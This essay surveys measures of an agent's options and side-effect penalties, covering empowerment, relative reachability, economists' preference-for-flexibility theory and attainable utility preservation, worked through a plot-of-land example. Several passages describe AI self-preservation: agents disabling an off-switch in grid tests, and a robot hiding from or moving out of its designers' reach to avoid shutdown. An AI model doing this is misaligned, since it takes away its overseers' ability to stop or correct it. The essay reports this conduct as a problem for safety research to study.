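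If the world is deterministic, the action settles the outcome, and no uncertainty remains for someone who knows the action. The mutual information is then equal to the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know it. That is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and for N outcomes it is log₂ N bits. So in a deterministic world,

empowerment(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach)

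If each use of the plot counts as an outcome, the owner's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, after ploughing and 1 bit after repairing or waiting. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order, so empowerment ranks the three actions the same way counting does.

Outcomes count separately only if the agent can distinguish them, so barley and oats count as one outcome if its sensors can't tell them apart. Chance also reduces the number of outcomes that count. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment in a simulated maze with one-way teleporters and finds that it collapses at their entrances. An agent that steps in can end up in several places, but it can't control which.

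Empowerment is a total, so it can stay the same when one option replaces another. Repairing the barn and waiting both leave the owner with 1 bit, although the wetland is the only option they share. Krakovna and colleagues give this as a reason not to use a drop in empowerment as a penalty for side effects, because an agent could destroy one option, create another, and receive no penalty.

The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the corridor with five cells, an agent that looks one step ahead can reach three cells from cell 2 and three from cell 3, so both have the same empowerment. Over two steps, it can reach four cells from cell 2 and all five from cell 3. Over four steps, it can reach every cell from any starting cell, so all five have the same empowerment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a related criticism that empowerment misses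 important facts about an agent's control that aren't local to its present position.

### Changing the list

All of these rules start from a list of things to count, and the axioms don't say where the list comes from. Merging the three cereals into one use, which made waiting beat ploughing under inclusion, also puts ploughing last in a count. By dividing other uses more finely, the owner can make any of her actions win:

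| How she lists the uses | Plough | Repair | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, barley, oats, museum, wetland | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cereals, museum, wetland | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| As in the first row, with three kinds of museum | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| As in the first row, with two kinds of wheat and three of wetland | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The land is the same in every row, and the finer lists are reasonable, since winter wheat is different from spring wheat and a marsh is different from a pond. Steiner proposed to measure freedom by the share of listed actions that a person is free to take, but dividing by the length of the list doesn't stop the ranking from reversing here. Ploughing gets 3/5 on the original list and 1/3 when cereals count as one use, while repairing and waiting go from 2/5 to 2/3.

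Relative reachability has the same weakness. Suppose a room contains a vase and a machine, each either intact or broken beyond repair. There are four states, and breaking either object has an undiscounted penalty of 0.5. Now suppose the designer records the position of a dial on the machine, which has nine settings while the machine works. There are now twenty states, and breaking the machine makes eighteen of them unreachable, so its penalty rises to 0.9 while the penalty for breaking the vase stays at 0.5. The designer might want this if the nine settings make nine kinds of widget, but if they only change the colour of a lamp, there is no reason for the higher penalty.

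Nobody can "treat all options equally" until someone decides how finely to divide the world into options. Dividing one part of the world more finely makes that part count for more.

### Traffic lights and worship

The philosopher Charles Taylor raised a different objection to counting in his 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*. He thought that even if people agreed on which options to count, some restrictions would be trivial and others grave. A new traffic light stops people from doing something they could do before, but hardly anybody would call that a loss of freedom worth mentioning. A law against worshipping as one believes takes away a freedom that matters much more.

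Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but presumably had far fewer traffic lights per head. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, most of them once a week, while nearly everyone had to stop at lights every day. One could therefore argue that Albania was freer because it restricted fewer acts. Taylor took this to show that people can't judge how free someone is without some sense of which purposes are significant.

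Ian Carter defended a measure without such judgments in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has "non-specific value", which doesn't reduce to the value of the particular things a person is free to do. If "more freedom" just meant "better options", praising freedom would add nothing to praising the options. Carter proposed measuring freedom by the physical extent, in space and time, of the actions open to a person, which is also his answer to the problem of how to divide those actions up.

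A defender of this approach can reasonably reply that Albania may well come out as less free if restrictions are counted by their extent. A red light rules out crossing one junction for a minute or so, while a ban on religion rules out every one of the many courses of action that include a service, a pilgrimage or a religious school. But this verdict depends on how much room worship takes up. A ban on an equally extensive activity that nobody cares about would count just as heavily, and a ban on silent prayer, which takes up hardly any space, would count for little.

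Van Hees agrees that one can define freedom without mentioning anyone's preferences, but he thinks they affect how much freedom is worth. An agent that keeps options open needs to know what those options are worth. A designer can therefore accept Carter's measure of freedom and still want the machine to give more weight to a worshipper's access to church than to a minute of a driver's time.

Carter's better argument here is that people often don't know which options will matter, as the designers of the factory robot didn't. Foster mentions a result that shows what kind of ignorance would justify counting. Kenneth Arrow proposed ranking option sets by how good the best option in each is expected to be, given the probabilities of the preferences the chooser might turn out to have. If every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, this method can give the same ranking as counting the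 options.

Suppose the owner gives 5 points to the use she will like best next year, 4 to the next, and so on down to 1. There are 120 ways to rank five uses. If all are equally likely, the best of any three uses will be worth 4.5 points on average and the best of any two will be worth 4, so ploughing, which keeps three uses open, scores higher. But this requires her to think that, if she likes wheat best, she is no more likely to rank barley second than the museum. If she will probably like all three cereals or none, having all three protects her little more than having one. Giving every ranking equal weight is a specific belief, and it isn't obvious that someone who simply doesn't know what she will like would hold it.

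### What recent work on empowerment counts

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) reach a similar condition when they ask whether a highly empowered state is a good place to wait for an unknown task. They prove that in worlds with finitely many states, empowerment guarantees the agent some minimum ability to adapt to its task if the task's reward comes from an *isotropic* distribution, roughly one that favours no direction among the possible rewards. If the distribution favours some directions, an empowered state can leave the agent unable to adapt at all. In continuous worlds, such as those in which a robot arm can be at any angle, even an agent with unlimited empowerment can have almost no ability to adapt.

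Continuous worlds also make it harder to tell separate outcomes apart. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) points out that if every action leads to a distinct state, empowerment is at its maximum everywhere and is useless for choosing between states. This usually happens in deterministic simulations of continuous control. The standard remedy is to add some noise, which blurs very close outcomes into one. The researcher chooses the amount of noise, but *C-STEP* (2026) shows that this needn't affect which states rank best. In its derivation, noise with standard deviation ε lowers the empowerment of every state by the same amount, ln(ε√(2πe)).

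The choice of variables affects the result. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) noted that an agent can leave parts of its sensor input out of the calculation, which directs empowerment toward chosen aspects of the world. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this a regular part of the design. Its agent learns many *skills*, or ways of behaving, while a second program tries to identify which skill the agent used from what happens afterwards. The more skills the program can tell apart from a given starting point, the higher the estimate of empowerment there. Another policy learns to go to places with high estimates. Ji and colleagues restrict by hand which variables count, because an agent could otherwise score well by changing things that are easy to control but don't matter.

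One of their tests uses Crafter, a game of survival and building, and counts only the agent's inventory toward its empowerment. If health and hunger counted too, the agent would gain empowerment by learning to make itself less healthy. With only the inventory counted, the agent gathered wood, made tools, avoided zombies and reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without being given a reward. This is impressive for an agent with no task, but someone had to know beforehand that it's worth being able to control the inventory and not worth being able to lower health.

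In another test, only the choice of variables changes. A simulated four-legged "ant" shares a walled arena with a ball. When Ji and colleagues count all 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles and position, the ant walks to the middle of the arena, where it has most room to move. When they count only the ball's position, the ant walks to the ball, and its skills consist of kicking the ball in different directions. The ant is given no goal in either version, but counting only the ball's position comes close to giving it the goal of playing football.

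Even with sensible variables, an agent that counts outcomes is biased against using up its options. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* tracks estimated empowerment as a robot gripper moves a block. The estimate rises as the gripper approaches and grasps the block, falls once the arm lifts it, because the gripper has to stay closed and can do less, and rises again when the arm comes down and lets go. Similarly, when Ji and colleagues gave a gripper three cubes, the policy for maximizing empowerment moved it close to them and kept it there, while separate skills did the pushing. That is a good position for a machine waiting for instructions, but if its owner wanted a block held in the air, counting outcomes would bias the machine against holding it there.

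## Weighting options by auxiliary goals

Most positions a robot gripper can reach are useless to its owner, but she might badly need one of them. An agent could therefore weight each option by how much it would help achieve some set of goals. Someone still has to pick the goals and decide how much each one matters.

### A sum over possible tastes

Economists had a version of this idea decades before AI researchers did. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. He assumed they never prefer a set to a larger one that contains it.

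If such a person knows exactly what she will want, she can judge a set by its best option, and the rest add nothing. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini use the example of a diner who has to choose a menu now for a dinner several months away. If she prefers a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with either one alone, she can't be certain which dish she will want.

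Kreps proved that, under fairly weak conditions, people who prefer flexibility in this way act as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. They rank option sets as if the value of a set A were

V(A) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and U(b, s) is how good option b would be for her if she had that taste. For each taste, she finds the value of the best option in the set A, and then adds up these values.

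Suppose the owner of the plot might come to care about food, wildlife or visitors, and rates each use from 0 to 1 for each of these goals:

| Use | Food | Wildlife | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Barley | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Oats | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Museum | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wetland | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |

(The wetland attracts birdwatchers and supplies a few eels.) The best value she can still attain for each goal then depends on what she does this year:

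| Action | Food | Wildlife | Visitors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plough the land | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Repair the barn | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Waiting scores highest, and ploughing, which won the simple count, scores lowest. Barley and oats add nothing because wheat is better for every goal. Listing winter and spring wheat separately wouldn't change the sums either, so the owner can no longer get the result she likes by dividing the uses more finely.

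She can still get it by dividing the goals. If she replaces "visitors" with "school groups" and "tourists", and gives each the values visitors had, repairing and waiting tie at 3.1. If she adds a third kind of visitor with the same values, repairing scores higher, 4.1 to 3.7. The problem with counting has moved from the list of options to the list of goals. This is probably still an improvement, because people seem more likely to agree on a short list of things land is good for than on how many kinds of wheat there are.

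Dekel and colleagues also question Kreps's assumption that a larger set of options is never worse. A diner who expects to be tempted by the cake may prefer a menu without it. Their model allows people to prefer committing in advance in this way.

### What a reasonable person might choose

The tastes in the sum don't have to be the chooser's own. In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu, whose earlier axioms had led to counting, proposed judging option sets by the preferences that a reasonable person might have. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, report one of their rules, by which A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if

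#(max(A) − A_B) ≥ #(max(B) − B_A)

The sign # means "the number of options in". The set max(A) contains every option that at least one reasonable preference ranks best in A. From these, the rule drops A_B, the options in A that no reasonable person would pick if the options in B were also available. It then does the same for B and compares how many options remain in each set.

If the three goals for the plot are the only reasonable preferences, ploughing scores 1, because everyone would choose wheat from the three cereals. Repairing and waiting score 2 each. The rule ignores poor options, but it only counts the rest, so the score doesn't reflect that the wetland is a fairly good substitute for the museum. It also gives an option that one reasonable person barely prefers the same weight as one that nearly everybody loves. The result depends heavily on whose preferences count as reasonable.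 If the owner also counts those of a porridge maker who ranks oats first and a brewer who ranks barley first, ploughing scores 3 and wins again.

Puppe and Xu examine a related rule, which can rank sets of options in a cycle. They call an option essential to a set if removing it would reduce the freedom the set offers. To compare two sets, they combine them and favor the one that contributes more of the combined set's essential options. Suppose one excellent option makes three mediocre ones inessential wherever it is available, but doesn't affect two others. The three mediocre options then beat the two others by 3 to 2, the two others beat the excellent option by 2 to 1, and the excellent option beats the three mediocre ones by 1 to 0. An agent that followed this rule might therefore have no best action.

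### Why choices don't reveal the probabilities

Kreps's sum contains no probabilities, but U(b, s) can naturally be read as the probability of taste s multiplied by how much the person would enjoy b if she had that taste. Only the product affects her choices. If the owner thinks she has a 20 percent chance of caring about visitors, and a museum would then be worth 5 to her, it adds 1 to the sum. It also adds 1 if the chance is 50 percent and the museum would be worth 2. Someone who watched her choose between option sets couldn't tell which was true, however many choices they saw. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, objects that existing representations generally can't separate tastes from beliefs about those tastes.

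Her choices don't even settle which tastes she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues discuss a diner who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Suppose there are three dishes, a, b and c. She might have three possible tastes, each of which gives 1 point to a single dish and nothing to the others, so that the value of a menu is the number of dishes on it. Or each of her tastes might rank all three dishes, awarding 3, 2 and 1 points:

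- a first, then c, then b
- b first, then a, then c
- c first, then b, then a

A menu with one dish is then worth 6, a menu with two is worth 8, and the full menu is worth 9. Under both accounts, she prefers longer menus, even though no taste appears in both.

Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose a menu offers dish a and a coin toss between b and c, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between a and b. If the diner will always want one dish and be indifferent between the other two, the new toss is worthless to her. If she will instead rank all three dishes, the new toss is the best item when she wants b most and a second. Dekel and colleagues prove that choices among such menus determine the set of possible tastes, provided that each taste follows the standard theory of choice under risk.

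Separating probability from strength of feeling requires still more information. Sadowski lets a person's choices depend on informative outside events. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, study choices over time and prove that, in their model, a person's beliefs about her future tastes can be determined from her behaviour. Nehring (1999) uses acts that lead to different option sets depending on what happens, and gives conditions under which a person maximizes the expected value of the best option.

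The owner can decide what to do with her land without separating how likely each goal is from how much it would matter, since only the product of the two enters the sum. But anyone who calls the weights probabilities does need to separate them, because an unlikely goal that would matter a great deal can have the same weight as a likely goal that would matter less.

### Attainable utility preservation

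In 2019, Turner and colleagues built the same idea into a penalty for machines called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a list of *auxiliary goals*, each a separate reward function. The agent isn't asked to pursue these goals, which are used only to measure what it could still achieve. The list doesn't have to include the correct goal.

Suppose the agent is in state s and considers action a. For each auxiliary goal i, it estimates the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could collect for that goal by taking a now and pursuing only that goal afterwards. It also estimates Qᵢ(s, ∅), the same figure for the no-op, which the symbol ∅ stands for. It then adds up the differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses:

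penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

This number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Doubling every reward for a goal doesn't change the best way to pursue it, but it doubles that goal's part of the penalty. The agent therefore divides by a scaling term, which can be its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Finally, it subtracts the result from its ordinary reward R, after multiplying by a number λ that sets how much the penalty counts:

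R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be. The scaling makes λ easier to choose, but it doesn't give the goals equal weight. If the designer doubles the rewards for one goal and leaves the rest unchanged, that goal still gets more weight.

Relative reachability is the special case in which each state has one auxiliary goal, which is to be in that state, and only losses count. AUP can use fewer, more interesting goals.

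If waiting is the no-op on the plot of land, ploughing changes the three attainable values by 0, 0.7 and 0.5, so its penalty is 1.2. Repairing the barn changes them by 0.8, 0 and 0.4, which gives the same penalty. Dividing by the scale of 2.5 gives 0.48 for both. At the default λ of 0.67 from the 2019 experiments, either action would have to earn the owner about 0.32 more this year than waiting does.

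The two penalties are equal, which is odd because, compared with waiting, ploughing makes two goals harder to achieve and none easier, while repairing makes one harder and one easier. Better prospects for visitors increase the penalty for repairing just as damage would. If only losses counted, repairing would have a penalty of 0.8 and ploughing would still have 1.2.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because a robot might hide to avoid being shut down. Hiding improves its prospects for almost every auxiliary goal, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Whether gains should count seems to depend on whose options they are. The argument for counting them is good for a robot whose designers may need to stop it, but the owner of the plot has no such overseer, and a penalty for making her land more useful doesn't serve her.

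### Thirty random goals in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, in episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. In the first grid, the side effect was pushing a crate into a corner, and in the second it was bumping into a person who paced back and forth. In the third, it was disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. In the fourth, the agent was rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and the side effect was putting the vase back on the belt afterwards. In the fifth, the side effect was blocking a pallet already on its way to a person.

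The auxiliary goals were random. Each gave every state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the default was 30 such goals, drawn afresh for every trial. One version of AUP, called *model-free*, learned everything by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, and Turner and colleagues averaged its performance over 50 trials. Another version used the learned auxiliary values together with a perfect model of the grid, which let it plan nine steps ahead. The table gives the cases in which each agent achieved the best available outcome:

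| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model-free AUP | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP with planning, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The model-free version failed on the off-switch because it compared actions over only one step. Suppose the single auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250. Doing nothing for one step still leaves it worth 249, because an agent pursuing the goal would disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, though being shut down would remove the full 250. The planning version compares doing nothing throughout with disabling the switch and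 then doing nothing. After nine steps, the agent is shut down in the first case and running in the second, so the penalty is large.

AUP's advantage over relative reachability in this comparison is weak evidence that measuring effects on goals works better than measuring effects on states. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counts only losses, and the AUP variant that counts only losses failed it too. Relative reachability failed the vase test because of its baseline, though Turner and colleagues note that it can pass that test with undiscounted reachability. They expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the rest of AUP's design.

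More surprisingly, the agent needed only about five random goals in the grid with the crate. If only goals resembling "don't trap the crate" were useful, the researchers would have had to draw an enormous number before finding one.

### Why random goals can work

Turner and colleagues attribute the result to a correlation between the attainable values of different goals. A random goal's highest reward could be in any state, and pushing the crate into the corner puts many states out of reach. The push therefore lowers the attainable value of most random goals, even though they don't refer to crates.

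As a simplified example, suppose a patient agent cares only about the best state it can reach and stay in, and a random goal gives each state a random value between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values is n/(n + 1) on average. In the earlier three-vase room, the agent can at first reach eight states, so the best one is worth 8/9 on average, or about 0.89. After one vase breaks, four states remain and the average falls to 0.80. It falls to 0.67 after the second and 0.50 after the third. Each breakage lowers the average, even though no one specified that vases are valuable. The third breakage lowers it by nearly twice as much as the first, whereas under relative reachability the first counted for four times as much as the third.

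The calculation also suggests why AUP tolerates actions that the agent can easily undo. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ between those states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.996 and k = 2, the limit is about 2, out of a possible total of 250. A lower discount factor weakens this protection relative to the total, because the agent's immediate surroundings matter more. In the 2019 tests, low values of γ produced a substantial penalty just for moving.

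Random goals can fail to reveal a loss when they have good substitutes for what was lost and the true goal doesn't. Suppose that pulling a lever permanently closes one wing of a building and opens another, and each wing contains 100 states. The best random reward in either wing averages about 0.99, and the two typically differ by only about 0.01, so the change barely affects the average random goal. But if the only machine the designers need is in the closed wing, they lose everything they wanted from the building. Adding rooms can make this problem worse because it gives random goals more substitutes.

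Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the method can also miss an agent's distant effects on the world, because these may not change its auxiliary values. For example, a factory robot could pollute a river it will never visit and remain just as able to achieve every auxiliary goal.

### One learned goal in SafeLife

The 2020 study tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states rather than the dozens in the small grids. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells for points. It gets no points for leaving the existing green patterns intact, and it can disrupt a changing pattern just by walking near it.

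The agent first spent 100,000 steps exploring at random, and a neural network learned to compress each image the agent saw into a single number from which the network could roughly reconstruct the image. That number became the reward for the only auxiliary goal, because a goal that gave each state its own random reward would be far too hard to learn here. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty, while Turner and colleagues gradually raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

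"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. It measured side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent. For most tasks, it used four sets of eight random levels and trained each agent five times on every set.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
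|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easier levels | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that doesn't describe the green cells, especially in the last task, where the agent also earned more points. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning as well as restrain it. But the size of the benefit varied a lot. In a separate test of different settings on the easier building task, the default version earned 98 percent of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects. Side effects on the training levels also tended to increase with the number of different levels the agents trained on.

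A simpler penalty for any change from the starting arrangement sometimes protected the green cells better than AUP did. It worked well in the three tasks where those cells would otherwise have stayed still, though it usually reduced the agent's reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP had the advantage of letting the agent move things and put them back.

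The single auxiliary goal is less arbitrary than "randomly generated" suggests. Nobody chose it by hand, but the network learned it from what varied in the agent's surroundings. When Turner and colleagues instead applied a random formula to a blurred picture, the agent earned about as much reward as PPO in the task of removing cells and caused about as many side effects. The same method cut side effects by 48 percent in the task with randomly appearing cells. AUP also did poorly with more than two auxiliary goals, although extra goals had reduced side effects in the small grids, and the researchers couldn't explain why. So goals are correlated enough to be useful, but the choice of goals still affects what the agent protects.

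### Weights as probabilities of the true goal

AUP uses auxiliary goals only for measurement, and the designer has no principle for weighting one more than another. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) supplies one. It describes a game in which a human knows the true goal, while the machine has only a probability for each possible goal until the human reveals the true one at some random later time. In the paper's everyday example, restaurant cooks don't know what customers will order, so before anyone arrives they prepare for the orders they think likely.

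If the human has the same probability p of revealing the goal at each step, the machine's best policy until then is the one that maximizes

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The symbol E means an average over the possible goals, weighted by the probability that each is the true one. R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V_R(s) is the most the machine could collect for that goal from there on. The formula therefore balances doing reasonably well now against being ready for whatever goal the human reveals.

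The same problem can be written as a penalty. The machine earns the average reward minus λ times the average drop in attainable value compared with doing nothing. Here λ = p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the human reveals the goal at each step, so λ is about 0.11 when p is 10 percent and 1 when p is 50 percent. This gives λ a definite meaning that it lacked in 2019, namely the odds that the human reveals the goal at each step.

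For the plot of land, write f, w and v for the probabilities that the true goal is food, wildlife or visitors. Setting aside what the owner earns this year, the three actions are worth:

- ploughing: 0.9f + 0.3w + 0.1v
- repairing the barn: 0.1f + w + v
- waiting: 0.9f + w + 0.6v

If the goals are equally likely, waiting is worth 0.83, repairing 0.70 and ploughing 0.43. But repairing is worth more than waiting whenever visitors are more than twice as likely as food to be the true goal. For example, if f is 0.2, w is 0.3 and v is 0.5, repairing is worth 0.82 and waiting 0.78.

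Waiting is at least as good as ploughing for each goal, so the owner can reject ploughing without estimating any probabilities, even though neither set of uses includes the other. Foster calls this a ranking by effective freedom, in which one set of options ranks at least as high as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. This method can't rank repairing against waiting, because one is better for visitors and the other for food.

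In this formula, gains count in favour of an action, so repairing gets credit for the 0.4 it adds for visitors, whereas AUP penalized it. Turner and colleagues haven't derived AUP itself from the game, and they describe the choice between counting losses, absolute changes or plain differences as "more of an art than a science". When they removed the absolute value from AUP in two of the small grids, the agent's behaviour didn't change.

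The game also leaves out the off-switch problem, which was the reason for the absolute value. It assumes that the machine's actions don't affect when the human reveals the goal. A real machine might hide from its designers or move out of their reach, and Turner and colleagues warn that maximizing its own ability to achieve goals could encourage this. The formula therefore guides a cook much better than it guides a robot that can avoid correction.

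The researchers compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty, revealing the true goal after ten steps. In the grid with the crate, AUP did better for 780 out of 1,000 random goals. In the grid with the pacing person, it did better for 493, and the median difference was close to zero. When the true goal was the task plus a large enough reason to avoid the side effect, AUP did far better in both grids, and it lost little when the researchers reversed that goal.

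Turner and colleagues don't know why the two grids differ, but for a typical random goal it made almost no difference whether the machine bumped into the pacing person. Avoiding the person scored better because the researchers had given the true goal a penalty for bumping into people. If the probabilities used as weights are meant to explain why the machine should avoid people, most of the probability has to go to goals that people would actually have.

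### Where the probabilities come from

Spreading probability evenly over all goals makes the result depend on how much detail the designer records about each object, so it isn't a neutral choice and has the same problem as counting states. In the earlier room with a vase and a machine, the simplified calculation for random goals shows that breaking either object lowers the average goal's value from 0.80 to 0.67. Once the designer records the machine's nine dial settings, breaking the machine lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.67, while breaking the vase lowers it only to 0.91.

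Turner and colleagues admit that the distribution is hard to specify in practice. They suggest that existing penalties may work reasonably well without depending much on the distribution, but they leave it to later work to show this. The five random goals and the single SafeLife goal offer some support for the suggestion, but the lever between two wings and the result for the pacing person are reasons to doubt it.

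The 2019 paper had already proposed a more practical source of goals. Designers could train a machine to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use what it learned about each task as an auxiliary goal when giving it a more ambitious task. The machine would then have a reason to avoid breaking vases, making messes or damaging the equipment. The proposal is attractive for a factory, where past tasks are a fair guide to future ones. But the weights would reflect which tasks the designers happened to train, so a worker's safety would count only if one of those tasks depended on it.

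Designers could also try to infer the probabilities from how people choose. The economists' results suggest that watching which options someone keeps open is not enough, since a likely goal and an unlikely but important one can lead to the same choice. For the plot of land, an assistant needs to know much less than the full distribution. It can reject ploughing immediately, and then it only has to find out, perhaps by asking the owner, whether visitors matter to her more than twice as much as food, after allowing for how likely she is to care about each.

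## Weighting options by what the principal wants

Suppose the assistant asks, and the owner says that next year she will probably care most about visitors. Pressed for numbers, she gives visitors a 70 percent chance, wildlife 20 percent and food 10 percent. The assistant can then multiply the best value that each action leaves for a goal by the weight of that goal:

| Action | Food (0.1) | Wildlife (0.2) | Visitors (0.7) | Total |
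|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plough the land | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Repair the barn | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Wait | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Repairing the barn ranks first when the weights come from the *principal*, the person or group the agent acts for. Waiting ranked first when the three goals had equal weight, and ploughing ranked first in the simple count of uses. The ranking changed because the weights did, while the land stayed the same.

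### The bucket beside the pool

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses an example meant to show that the weights have to come from what the principal wants. A bucket of water stands at the edge of a swimming pool, and a robot crossing the area may knock it in. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill is a disaster if the water is special, such as a sample that took someone months to collect. The two spills are almost the same physically, because the water mixes with the pool and can't be recovered in either case. A penalty based only on which states the robot can still reach will therefore treat them alike.

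Random auxiliary goals don't solve this. If the designer's description of the world includes the bucket's exact contents, many random goals will depend on them, and the robot will protect every bucket it meets. If the description leaves the contents out, the robot will protect none. The robot also can't simply never touch a bucket, because sometimes it has to, for instance to reach a fire on the other side of the pool.

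Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher behind relative reachability, answered that designers can adjust the overall strength of the penalty to reflect how urgent the task is, and the weights on particular states or goals to reflect how much the water matters. She didn't think this necessarily required defining human preferences. But a designer who gives the sample a high weight and tap water a low one has supplied the information that Armstrong said was missing.

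### Whether a measure can do without values

Turner at first wanted to keep such information out of measures of an agent's impact. His early list of requirements said the measures should be *value-agnostic*, meaning that an agent could apply them without knowing many complicated facts about human goals. Designers want a penalty for side effects as protection in case they fail to teach the machine what people value. If the penalty depends on the same teaching, that failure can undermine the penalty too.

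Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any measure could be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still leave the machine able to do useful work. He argued that people might have cared so much about being better than machines at games that a program which beat them at Go would have been a catastrophe. A measure that permits the program therefore seems to depend on people not caring that much. Turner replied that our goals aren't of this form, and that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people can always switch off a Go program. That is a good answer for very large harms, but "our goals aren't of this form" is itself a claim about what people value. Shah said that he hadn't proved his view.

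Turner later noted on the list that he no longer endorsed this way of grading measures. He didn't concede Shah's point in that note, and the worry about two safeguards failing together is still reasonable.

Krakovna sided with Shah, even though her own measure gives every state the same weight. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, she said that a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is "probably not possible". The host, Daniel Filan, had asked about a butterfly that flaps its wings and so changes all the weather on Earth a year later. Nobody would want to penalize the butterfly, but most people would want to penalize an agent that steered a hurricane into a major city. Both actions change an enormous number of states, and the obvious difference is that people care about the effects of only one. Krakovna suggested that preferences could enter through the features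 a measure uses to describe the world, the weights on the reachable options, or both.

### When the agent is certain

Weighting options by what the principal wants can also make some of them worthless. If the assistant were certain that the owner would care only about visitors, only the best option would count, as in Kreps's model. Repairing the barn would be worth 1 because of the museum, and the wetland would add nothing, so the assistant would have no reason to stop the builders from paving it.

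At the owner's weights, the museum alone is worth 0.70 and the museum with the wetland 0.91, so the wetland adds 0.21. If she put the chance of visitors at 90 percent and split the rest evenly, it would add only 0.055. The case for keeping spare options therefore weakens as the agent becomes more confident, even if that confidence is unjustified. An assistant that rounds the owner's 70 percent up to certainty still picks the right action this year, but it has no reason to object when the builders ask about the wetland.

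The owner's numbers could also mean that she already knows she wants a fixed mixture of seven parts visitors, two parts wildlife and one part food. Under that single preference, the museum is worth 0.70, the wetland 0.63 and wheat 0.22. Repairing is still the best choice, but only because it keeps the museum possible, and she loses nothing if the wetland is no longer possible. So before the assistant uses the weights to protect spare options, it has to find out whether they describe a mixture she wants now or uncertainty about what she will want later.

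### The charge of circularity

An assistant that knows the weights might not need a penalty, since it could simply pursue what its owner wants. Krakovna raised this problem herself on AXRP. A penalty that needs information about human preferences may be no easier to build than a machine that learns those preferences and acts on them. She was unsure, but she thought a separate reward term for avoiding side effects might at least be easier for people to inspect. That would be useful to engineers, but it wouldn't reduce how much the machine has to know.

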